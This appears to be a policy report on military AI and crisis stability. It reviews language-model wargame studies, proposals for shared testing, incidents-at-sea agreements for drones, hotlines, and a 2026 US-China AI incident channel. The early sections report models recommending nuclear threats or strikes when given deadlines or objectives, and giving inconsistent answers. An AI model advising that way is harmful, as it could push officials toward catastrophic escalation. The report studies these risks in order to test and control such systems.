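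More runs would help only if researchers also vary the set-up. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same question agreed for just 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different doctrines. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that decisions also changed when models wrote their answers freely, so the instability is not just a product of multiple-choice questions.

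Panda and Reddie are right that games between models reveal nothing about how people would fight a nuclear war, but a government that plans to take advice from a model needs to know how the model behaves. League and Dawson's explanation should not reassure such a government much, because officials will give their software objectives and real crises have deadlines. If these conditions make a model recommend nuclear use, the danger remains even though the model has no fixed tendency to escalate. The experiments do not show that AI would start a nuclear war, but they do show that a model that looks restrained in one test can behave quite differently after changes its users might think trivial.

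### From playing a leader to advising one

No government is known to let a language model make nuclear decisions. A model inside a decision-support system such as Maven is more likely to summarise reports, estimate what an opponent will do or list options. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues came closer to this kind of use by asking models for recommendations, though the models still had to choose a course of action for a whole country.

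The forecasts in Payne's games are closer to threat assessment. Claude's were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. That margin is loose near the bottom of the scale, where 50 points separate a diplomatic protest from a border incursion. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression and Gemini to overestimate it. In the model of first strikes, an adviser with Gemini's bias would raise p, the leaders' estimate of the chance of attack, without recommending a strike. Depending on the model, 6 to 11% of forecasts were far too low, including some made just before a nuclear attack.

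The harm a bad forecast does depends on whether people believe it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft in a simulated military task and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also affected the results. If officers respond the same way, a short introductory course could lead sceptics to trust the software too much.

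Members of the public looking at aircraft may behave differently from generals in a crisis, but experience does not make people immune to automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and army and navy air defences, and concluded that the bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. They recommend changes to training, design and procedures.

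Jacquelyn Schneider's crisis games at the Hoover Institution put people closer to the relevant decisions. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players led a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. As mentioned earlier, overconfidence in a cyber weapon encouraged first strikes in these games. Some teams also learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable. This did not immediately push players to strike first, but it did lead some to delegate launch authority or automate the response. So players were readier to strike when they thought a first strike would do them less harm (a lower F) than when they thought waiting had become more dangerous (a higher S). This is somewhat reassuring about the risk of panicked strikes, but not about the risk from tools that seem to make a clean victory possible.

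In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the researchers told some teams of experts before the first move that the AI weapon was highly accurate and told others that it was not. They also varied how well the crew had been trained. Neither made a significant difference to the teams' decisions. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that publishing a tool's error rate may not be enough to make officials use it carefully.

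The missing experiment would combine the two kinds of research by having experienced officials play the same crisis with and without advice from a language model. Some of the models would have a known bias, so researchers could measure how much of it ended up in the officials' decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recommends experimental wargames of this general kind to study decision-support AI that governments keep secret. According to the report, a 1983 American wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

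### Who could run shared tests

Rival states have a reason to run such tests together. A tool that recommends nuclear threats whenever a deadline approaches endangers both China and the United States, whichever of them uses it. Researchers can do some of this work without anyone's permission. Jensen and colleagues tested four Chinese models alongside American ones, and researchers in Beijing can do the same. But the results provide little evidence about military systems, because the same model can behave differently when given different instructions, documents and tools.

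A shared test could use invented countries and crises written by specialists from several states. It would vary the deadline, the objective, the language and the country that the model advises. Each government would run the test on its own premises, using the system its officers use, and report only summary results: how often the system recommended a threat or a strike, how often it changed its answer, and which changes in wording affected its recommendations. It would not have to reveal its instructions to the system, its intelligence or its real plans. The organisers should keep some scenarios secret until the day of the test so that nobody can train a model to pass.

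The number of runs would be manageable. To be 95% confident that a system makes a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs without seeing it. That confidence applies only to crises like those in the test, and a real one may be different.

Even totals could be sensitive because, as League and Dawson point out, a state gains an advantage by knowing what advice its adversary's software is likely to give. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude beat GPT-5.2 largely by exploiting GPT-5.2's restraint. A government might therefore refuse to publish results for a system in service but agree to share the faults it found in retired versions and how it fixed them. That would reveal less and still help the other side avoid the same faults.

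Shared tests would not amount to verification, because a state could run them on a more cautious model than the one its officers use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Shared tests are better suited to helping each government find faults in its own systems, which it has good reason to do honestly.

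League and Dawson want wargaming institutions, universities, AI developers and national laboratories to work together. The work would start with a few hundred runs of a single model to test whether goals or menus cause escalation. Laboratories such as Livermore have the computers and security clearances, but Livermore also designs nuclear weapons, so Chinese or Russian officials would be unlikely to accept it as a referee.

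The AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, are a better source of common methods. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test models before release, and institutes from several countries have run joint tests in different languages. That experience is useful given Touchent's results. Most institutes would need to bring in experts on nuclear crises. Their international network does not include China or Russia, so a test under its name could look like a Western standard. The institutes could publish the test protocol and let outsiders use it without joining the network.

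A neutral laboratory, perhaps in Switzerland or Singapore, could hold the secret scenarios and use them to test models that anyone can download. Chemical weapons inspection offers a partial precedent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends laboratories identical samples without telling them what is inside and checks their analyses, and American, Chinese and Russian laboratories have taken part. The precedent is only partial because a crisis, unlike a chemical sample, usually has no correct answer.

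The laboratory would also need to test people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with those of their models, so they could not say whether recommending a nuclear threat in 22% of answers is unusual. The Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative already offers its crisis game materials to anyone who wants to host the game. A neutral host could run one game with retired officials from the United States, China and Russia, then run the same game with the models. Officials from the three countries may well disagree about what counts as escalation, and their governments would learn something from that disagreement even without the comparison to models.

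## Drones, uncrewed vessels and agreements on military incidents

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and on 25 May 1972 the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet Navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. From 1973, officers from the two navies met every year to review real encounters between their forces. The agreement assumes that every ship and aircraft has someone aboard who can see a signal and answer it, which is not true of drones and uncrewed vessels.

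### How the 1972 agreement works

Ordinary collision rules set out which of two passing ships must give way, but they do not fully cover a ship that follows another to spy on it. No international rules covered aircraft flying close to foreign warships. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement requires shadowing ships to keep a safe distance, ships to stay out of each other's formations, and captains to avoid manoeuvring in crowded waters. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also bans mock attacks on non-military ships.

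The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to commanders, lists other banned acts. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, shine searchlights into a bridge or cockpit, use lasers harmfully, or deliberately interfere with communications. These bans make intentions easier to judge, because an aimed gun is stronger evidence of an attack when neither navy aims at the other for practice. But a crew that breaks the rule out of bravado then also looks more like an attacker.

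Ships announce their manoeuvres by flag, flashing light or radio, using an agreed table of signals. On the radio they call each other "U.S. WARSHIP" and "RUSSIAN WARSHIP". After a suspected violation, the captain reports promptly, and naval headquarters can take the matter up with the Russian naval attaché. Under the instruction, these exchanges are not diplomatic protests. A full report follows within 15 working days, with a timeline, a chart of both ships' movements and preferably video. The two navies discuss the reports at the annual review.

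### Whether it reduced incidents

The review continued even in years when US-Soviet relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress, and the Americans went to Moscow in May, where their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

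In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when Soviet harassment formed a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The changes that followed particular complaints are better evidence than the overall decline in incidents, which better relations in the 1970s may also have helped to cause. Incidents continued, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review Incidents at Sea* (2018) mentions a list of more than 300 reportable ones since 1972 between the United States and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies. Counts also depend on captains filing reports. In its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), the US Navy complained that underreporting of incidents with Russia was weakening its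 position at the annual talks.

### The 2014 code

In April 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum whose members include the American, Chinese and Russian navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code gives similar advice on safe distances, radio calls and aiming weapons. But it is voluntary, does not cover coast guards, and has no equivalent of the attaché channel or the annual review of incidents.

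The United States and China signed a memorandum on safe encounters in 2014. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, notes that Chinese warships have nonetheless risked collisions with American ones, and that China tends to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour. The Soviet Navy, by contrast, kept attending the annual reviews under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement when relations were poor, which is when the reviews were most useful.

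Neither the 1972 agreement nor the 2014 code properly covers uncrewed vessels. The 1972 text defines an aircraft as "manned" and a warship as having a crew under naval discipline. It covers submarines only on the surface, so an underwater drone would fall outside it for most of its voyage even if the two navies changed the definition. As Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident*, the 2014 code also excludes uncrewed vessels from its definition of warships. The code provides no means of communicating with them either. The gap is growing, with 60 programmes in 17 countries to develop uncrewed vessels, according to *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

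### When nobody is aboard

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. "We had nobody in the drone," President Trump said afterwards, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the absence of a crew kept the shootdown from starting a wider war. This is probably right, but Trump still prepared to strike Iranian targets that night. By his own account, he called off the attack ten minutes beforehand because it might kill 150 people.

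Turkey provides a neater comparison. It shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) had national security practitioners respond to the shootdown of an American military aircraft. Some groups learned that it had a crew and others that it was a drone, while the rest of the scenario stayed the same. Lin-Greenberg expected the loss of a drone to provoke less anger and less desire to weaken the enemy's forces. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk about this research, every team retaliated for the crewed aircraft and no team proposed retaliatory strikes for the drone. A survey experiment with military officers also supported the theory.

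But governments may also take more risks with drones. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Opponents may also be more willing to shoot drones down. Dizikes (2025) writes in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but intercepted three crewed fighters that flew into Estonia in September 2025 rather than shooting them down.

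The overall danger from using drones depends on how many more incidents there are and how much less dangerous each one is. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 1% chance of leading to serious fighting. Their yearly risk is about 10%. If drones cut the chance to 0.1% but raise the number of incidents to 50, the risk falls to about 5%. With 200 incidents, it rises to about 18%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a government that considers only how calmly its rival reacted to the last lost drone is ignoring the number of incidents.

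On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it, and one of them struck its propeller. The Reaper's remote operators had to bring it down in the sea. American officials said the harassment was deliberate but were unsure whether the collision was. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had manoeuvred sharply. The United States then released video from the drone's camera. Shugart writes that the Russian pilots' actions would have broken the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew.

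The Reaper had a pilot on the ground who could report what commands it had been given. If it had been flying itself, Russia could have wondered whether a turn came from an officer's order, the software or a failed part. There is little evidence on how governments would handle this uncertainty, because Lin-Greenberg's games varied only whether a crew was aboard. In a RAND wargame published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but one game cannot show how often that would happen.

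### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The four days of fighting that followed included the two countries' first large exchange of drones.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | India hit nine sites that it called terrorist camps. Pakistan said it shot down five Indian jets. India later admitted losing some aircraft. |
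| 8 May | India sent drones against air defence radars, including one at Lahore, and said it was answering an overnight Pakistani attack on its bases. Pakistan denied that attack. |
| Night of 8–9 May | India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places, perhaps to test its air defences. Pakistan denied it. |
| 10 May | India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan hit Indian bases with missiles and drones. A ceasefire began at 5 p.m. Indian time. |

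Both countries lost many drones without treating each loss as a reason for war, as one would expect from Lin-Greenberg's research. Yet the fighting spread from camps to radars to air bases within four days. A drone's target can matter more than its lack of a crew. An attack on air defence radars looks like preparation for a bigger raid, which gives the other side reason to raise its estimate of p, the chance of a major attack.

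False information made the fighting harder to follow. Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked Karachi's port. Video game footage circulated as combat footage, and a doctored video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. Officers had better sources, but politicians in both countries faced a public that might demand revenge for attacks that never happened or expect more after false reports of victory.

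The directors of military operations in the Indian and Pakistani armies have a telephone hotline. India's director said he tried to use it to explain the first strikes, and that Pakistan brusquely rebuffed him. On 10 May, according to India, his Pakistani counterpart called at 3:35 p.m., and they agreed to stop firing at five. The United States said it had brokered the ceasefire and Pakistan thanked it, while India insisted the two armies had settled the matter themselves. American pressure may well have produced the decision to stop. The hotline then let the two officers set a time and pass the order down. They spoke again two days later, after each side accused the other of violations.

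Whether India attacked nuclear-related sites is disputed. The Arms Control Association says it did, and cites the attack as an example of the danger from autonomous weapons, but offers no evidence. Matt Korda, a SIPRI researcher, also spoke in June 2025 of strikes on nuclear-related military infrastructure. One of the bases India hit, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and outside researchers think that other bases it hit may host aircraft with a nuclear role. Satellite pictures also seemed to show an impact in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base, where Pakistan is thought to have nuclear storage tunnels.

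An Indian air marshal denied on 12 May that India had hit the Kirana Hills. The International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation, although this would not rule out a hit on a command centre or an empty tunnel. Most accounts also say that India attacked the air bases with missiles, which does not fit the Arms Control Association's example well. The public evidence supports the claim that India struck bases with possible nuclear links, but it does not show that India was trying to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officers, however, had to judge India's intent within minutes and without the later pictures.

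India and Pakistan already have several agreements to reduce such risks. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these every January. The lists are secret and nobody verifies them. The agreement's definition of an installation centres on reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, so it probably does not cover an air base or a headquarters. A 1991 agreement requires each country's combat aircraft to stay at least 10 kilometres from the other's airspace but does not mention drones. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests but not of cruise missile tests.

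That last gap was a problem in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. India did not publicly acknowledge the accident for two days. It first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. India needed months to explain its own missile, so a rival is unlikely to work out the cause of such a launch while the missile is in the air. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry but did not get one. The UN has had military observers in Kashmir since 1949, but India has argued since 1972 that their mandate has lapsed.

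### The proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would not have to be legally binding. A major advantage is that rivals can observe how an uncrewed craft behaves, even though they cannot inspect its code. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss marking these craft as a measure to accompany the agreement. Shugart's later work supplies much of the detail on lost craft.

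The clause on right of way would adapt the existing collision rules, which require a lookout. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* raises the question of how a vessel without a crew could keep one or help people in distress at sea. Cameras could probably serve as a lookout, and a vessel that cannot take people aboard could at least report where they are. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, is working on such questions for commercial ships. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that voluntary rules were generally expected in 2026 and mandatory ones in 2030. Navies would have to adopt their own version.

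Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a craft is. Other navies could not check that these markings were true, and a craft can switch from remote control to autonomy during a voyage. Even operators have misunderstood what their own systems were doing. Markings would be more useful if they showed who owns the craft, how to reach its operators and whether they have lost control of it. Ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights at night, and Shugart wants an equivalent for an uncrewed craft that has "gone rogue". A navy could abuse this signal to excuse an intrusion, but the excuse would be less believable each time.

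Declared behaviour means telling rivals in advance what a craft will do. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of warning that an autonomous ship will return fire. If every navy programmed its craft to fire only when fired on, none would start a fight. But the Russian pilots over the Black Sea dumped fuel and never fired, and it is hard to define when such harassment becomes an attack. Returning fire could also kill people over the loss of a machine, and drone incidents stay small mainly because nobody dies in them. According to CNAS's 2024 study, a rival might also provoke a craft on purpose to learn how it reacts. A more modest declaration, for example that unarmed surveillance craft will hold course and speed when others approach, would avoid most of these problems.

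Lost craft have caused several disputes. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. Iran seized American sail drones twice in 2022, calling them a hazard to shipping, and released them after US warships arrived. The US-China memorandum of 2014 forbids either side from salvaging the other's military vessels without consent, but Shugart finds that its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. A new clause could let the finder move a drifting craft out of a shipping lane, provided it reports the find at once and returns the craft. The owner would still have to assume the finder had examined it.

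The other clauses depend on the one that assigns responsibility. The state that sends out a craft should be responsible for what the craft does, whether an officer ordered the act, the software chose it or a part failed. Otherwise states could avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Identifying the responsible state can be difficult, since many countries buy the same models and contractors operate some of them. Horowitz and Scharre want military officers to consult after incidents, possibly by hotline. The agreement could give the state that owns the craft 24 hours to say whether it had ordered the act. That state might lie, but the other navy could compare its answers with recorded tracks at an annual review.

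### Objections, and who could adopt it

Horowitz and Scharre themselves name the most serious objection, which is that states abandon rules that put them at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to stop and search merchant ships before sinking them. Submarines that surfaced to do this exposed themselves to attack, and states stopped following the rule. A drone that must stay visible, broadcast its owner's name and keep its distance may be of little use for spying. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, argues that gaps in maritime law let states use uncrewed vessels for harassment with few legal consequences. States that benefit from those gaps have a reason to keep them open, though Baker warns that they may misjudge how much their targets will tolerate.

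An agreement might also fail in the crisis it was meant for. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes an exercise run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution in which both superpowers sent large numbers of uncrewed craft into a dispute over the South China Sea. Shugart concludes from it that governments might set the rules aside in a full crisis, because attacking a drone lets them show resolve without killing anyone. Rules that protected drones as fully as crewed ships could remove that option. An agreement that works only in calmer times could still prevent some crises. India and China's border agreements did not stop their troops from fighting in 2020, but CNAS's 2024 study suggests that the agreements are why the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns.

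UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* objects that a 1972-style deal would flatter a Chinese navy without global reach, and that the two countries read the law of the sea in opposite ways. The first objection is out of date, since China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships. The legal disagreement is still a serious obstacle to any rule about where drones may go. Horowitz and Scharre suggest closing some disputed areas to autonomous craft, but a government may see staying away as giving up its claim. Rules about distance and signals avoid this problem because they apply wherever two craft meet.

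The United States and Russia could start by changing the definitions in the 1972 agreement, which they amended by an exchange of notes in 1998. Their navies held the agreement's annual consultations in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021), and CBS News reported that the two countries agreed to resume military dialogue in February 2026. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union. These countries could make the same change.

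The Western Pacific Naval Symposium could extend its 2014 code to uncrewed vessels. Shugart proposes that the United States and friendly navies, such as those of Japan, Indonesia and the Philippines, declare that they will follow the code with their own uncrewed craft before China agrees. They would give up little, because they would probably programme their craft that way anyway, but China may distrust rules that the United States wrote first.

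The Indian Ocean Naval Symposium, which includes India, Pakistan and Iran, could adopt its own code. India and Pakistan committed in 1999 to concluding an incidents-at-sea agreement but never have, so they may accept a voluntary regional code more readily than another bilateral treaty. The code would not cover drones over Kashmir, so the two armies would have to extend the 1991 airspace agreement to include them.

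## Hotlines, notification centres and the US-China channel for AI incidents

Annual reviews suit navies that want to stop a pattern of harassment, but a government that has just seen something alarming needs an explanation within hours or minutes. For this, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders and a pair of centres through which officials send routine notices. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI.

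### The hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in translation. The two governments agreed the following June to connect their capitals directly, and the line opened on 30 August 1963. It was a teleprinter link, never the red telephone shown in films. Text leaves less room for mishearing than speech and gives a leader time to consult advisers before answering. Each side writes in its own language and the receiver translates. Military crews that include translators staff the American end around the clock at the Pentagon's command centre. They test the line every hour with harmless texts, such as passages from novels, to find faults before anyone needs it.

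President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages during the Arab-Israeli war. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and told Kosygin over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers would have had to guess why American warplanes were heading into a war that Moscow's allies were losing.

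Leaders can choose whether to use the hotline, whereas the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers mainly carry notices that agreements require. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the centres in September 1987 and opened them the next year. The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the Defence Ministry, and both have officers on duty day and night. Most messages follow agreed formats, with the same items in the same order, so an officer can quickly find the date and place of a launch. The centres may also send voluntary messages as a sign of goodwill.

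| Agreement | What a state must report | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, nuclear accidents | Unexplained incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects on warning systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | In force |
| 1988, missile launches | Date, launch area and impact area of every intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | In force |
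| 1989, exercises | One major exercise a year that includes heavy bombers | At least 14 days before | In force |
| New START, 2011 | Changes in the number, place and status of nuclear missiles, launchers and bombers | Mostly within five days afterwards | Expired February 2026 |

The agreements of 1971, 1988 and 1989 do not depend on New START, so they remained in force after it expired. Notices under New START itself had mostly stopped three years earlier. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The United States began withholding its New START notices that June.

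The surviving notices are the most useful ones in a crisis, because they explain what a warning crew may be about to see. New START's notices mainly helped each side keep an accurate count of the other's forces, but they also kept the centres busy. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 of them in the treaty's first 12 years, or about six a day. Missile tests and one exercise a year generate far less traffic, so duty officers now get less practice.

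The centres still worked during the war in Ukraine. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, but the Kremlin said Russia had sent an automatic warning half an hour before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed it had received brief notice. Russia had an obvious reason to send the warning, because the missile can carry nuclear warheads and American satellites would detect the launch.

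### A notice that did not reach the radar crew

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. In December, Norway had told Russia and other governments about the planned launch. The notice reached Russian diplomats, but nobody passed it to the early warning radar crews. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those Norway usually launched. On radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode high up and blind Russia's radars before a bigger attack.

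The alarm went up the chain of command within minutes. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, used his nuclear briefcase, the device for consulting his commanders and authorising a strike. Officers soon saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes. Specialists still disagree about how seriously anyone took the alarm, and Yeltsin may have exaggerated it.

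Bayes' rule shows how much the lost notice could have helped. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that begins like this, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an innocent launch that looks the same and that the crew does not expect. When such a rocket appears, the chance of an attack is

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0001) = about 9%.

Norway's notice gave a 27-day window, from 15 January to 10 February. A crew that knew this would have put the chance of an innocent launch on any given day in the window at about 1 in 27, and its estimate of the chance of an attack would have fallen to about 0.03%. Even a vague notice is therefore very useful, provided it reaches the person watching the screen.

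The Russian and American centres already existed in 1995, but the launch agreement covered only the two countries' own long-range missiles. Norway sent its notice through ordinary diplomatic channels, and foreign ministries have little practice in alerting radar crews. The Russian centre is inside the Defence Ministry, so a notice sent there can reach the crews more easily, although someone still has to pass it on. The incident strengthened the case for a shared American-Russian warning centre.

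Software could now automatically display a launch notice beside the radar track. This is one of the safer uses of computers in early warning, but an attacker could time a strike to fall within an announced window, or a hacker could insert a fake notice. The crew should therefore see the notice and the radar track as separate items, and the software should never cancel an alarm because a launch was due. The notice also gives an impact area, so the crew can check whether the missile is heading there.

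### Asking for an explanation in Europe

In Europe, the Vienna Document, which the 57 countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) last updated in 2011, requires at least 42 days' notice of exercises with 9,000 troops or more, except those held without warning to the troops involved, to test their readiness. A state can also use the OSCE's computer network to demand an explanation of another state's unusual military activity, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours.

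Ukraine used these procedures in 2014, when Russian troops took over Crimea. It also invited foreign officers to come and look, as the document allows, but armed men stopped them at the entrance to Crimea. In April 2021 Ukraine asked Russia about the troops gathering near its border, and Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed. Ukraine made another request on 11 February 2022. Russia again gave no satisfactory explanation, skipped the meeting, and invaded on 24 February. The three Baltic states asked Belarus a similar question that month and found its answer unconvincing.

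Russia had no misunderstanding to clear up, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of communication. Procedures of this kind can prevent a war that neither side wants but cannot stop a planned invasion. Still, a government running a real exercise could have answered easily, so Russia's silence gave other governments one more reason to believe American warnings of an invasion.

Russia has since largely stopped taking part in the document's exchanges of military data, though some contact continues. Belarus invited foreign observers to a joint exercise with Russia in September 2025, and American officers attended. A few days before the exercise began, around 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and Belarus warned the Polish military that stray drones were on their way. Poland's most senior general confirmed the warning and said it had helped. Belarus is Russia's closest ally, and the Belarusian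 and Polish armies distrust each other, but the warning arrived in time because officers on both sides were willing to talk.

### How the US-China channel came about

According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent had just met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the two sides also discussed early warnings of potential AI threats.

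Presidents Xi and Trump met on 24 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the new name. But the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and describes the channel as one for "AI incidents".

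The difference in names matters more for an incident channel than for a press release. Outside the White House, "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. A program that sorts radar tracks is AI, but few people would call it superintelligent. If the two governments never agree on a definition, an official who doesn't want to report a fault can argue that the agreement doesn't cover it.

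The Chinese list covers military communications separately, saying that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the working-level contacts as an effort to make US-China stability more durable.

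Bessent described the American aims for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump was to attend an Asia-Pacific summit, would advance the dialogue.

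Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The incident channel probably survived the disagreement over regulation because neither country has to slow its AI development to use one, which makes it easier to accept.

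### What the two governments have not disclosed

When the agreement became public, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. These details were still not public seven weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what the receiver of an alert should do.

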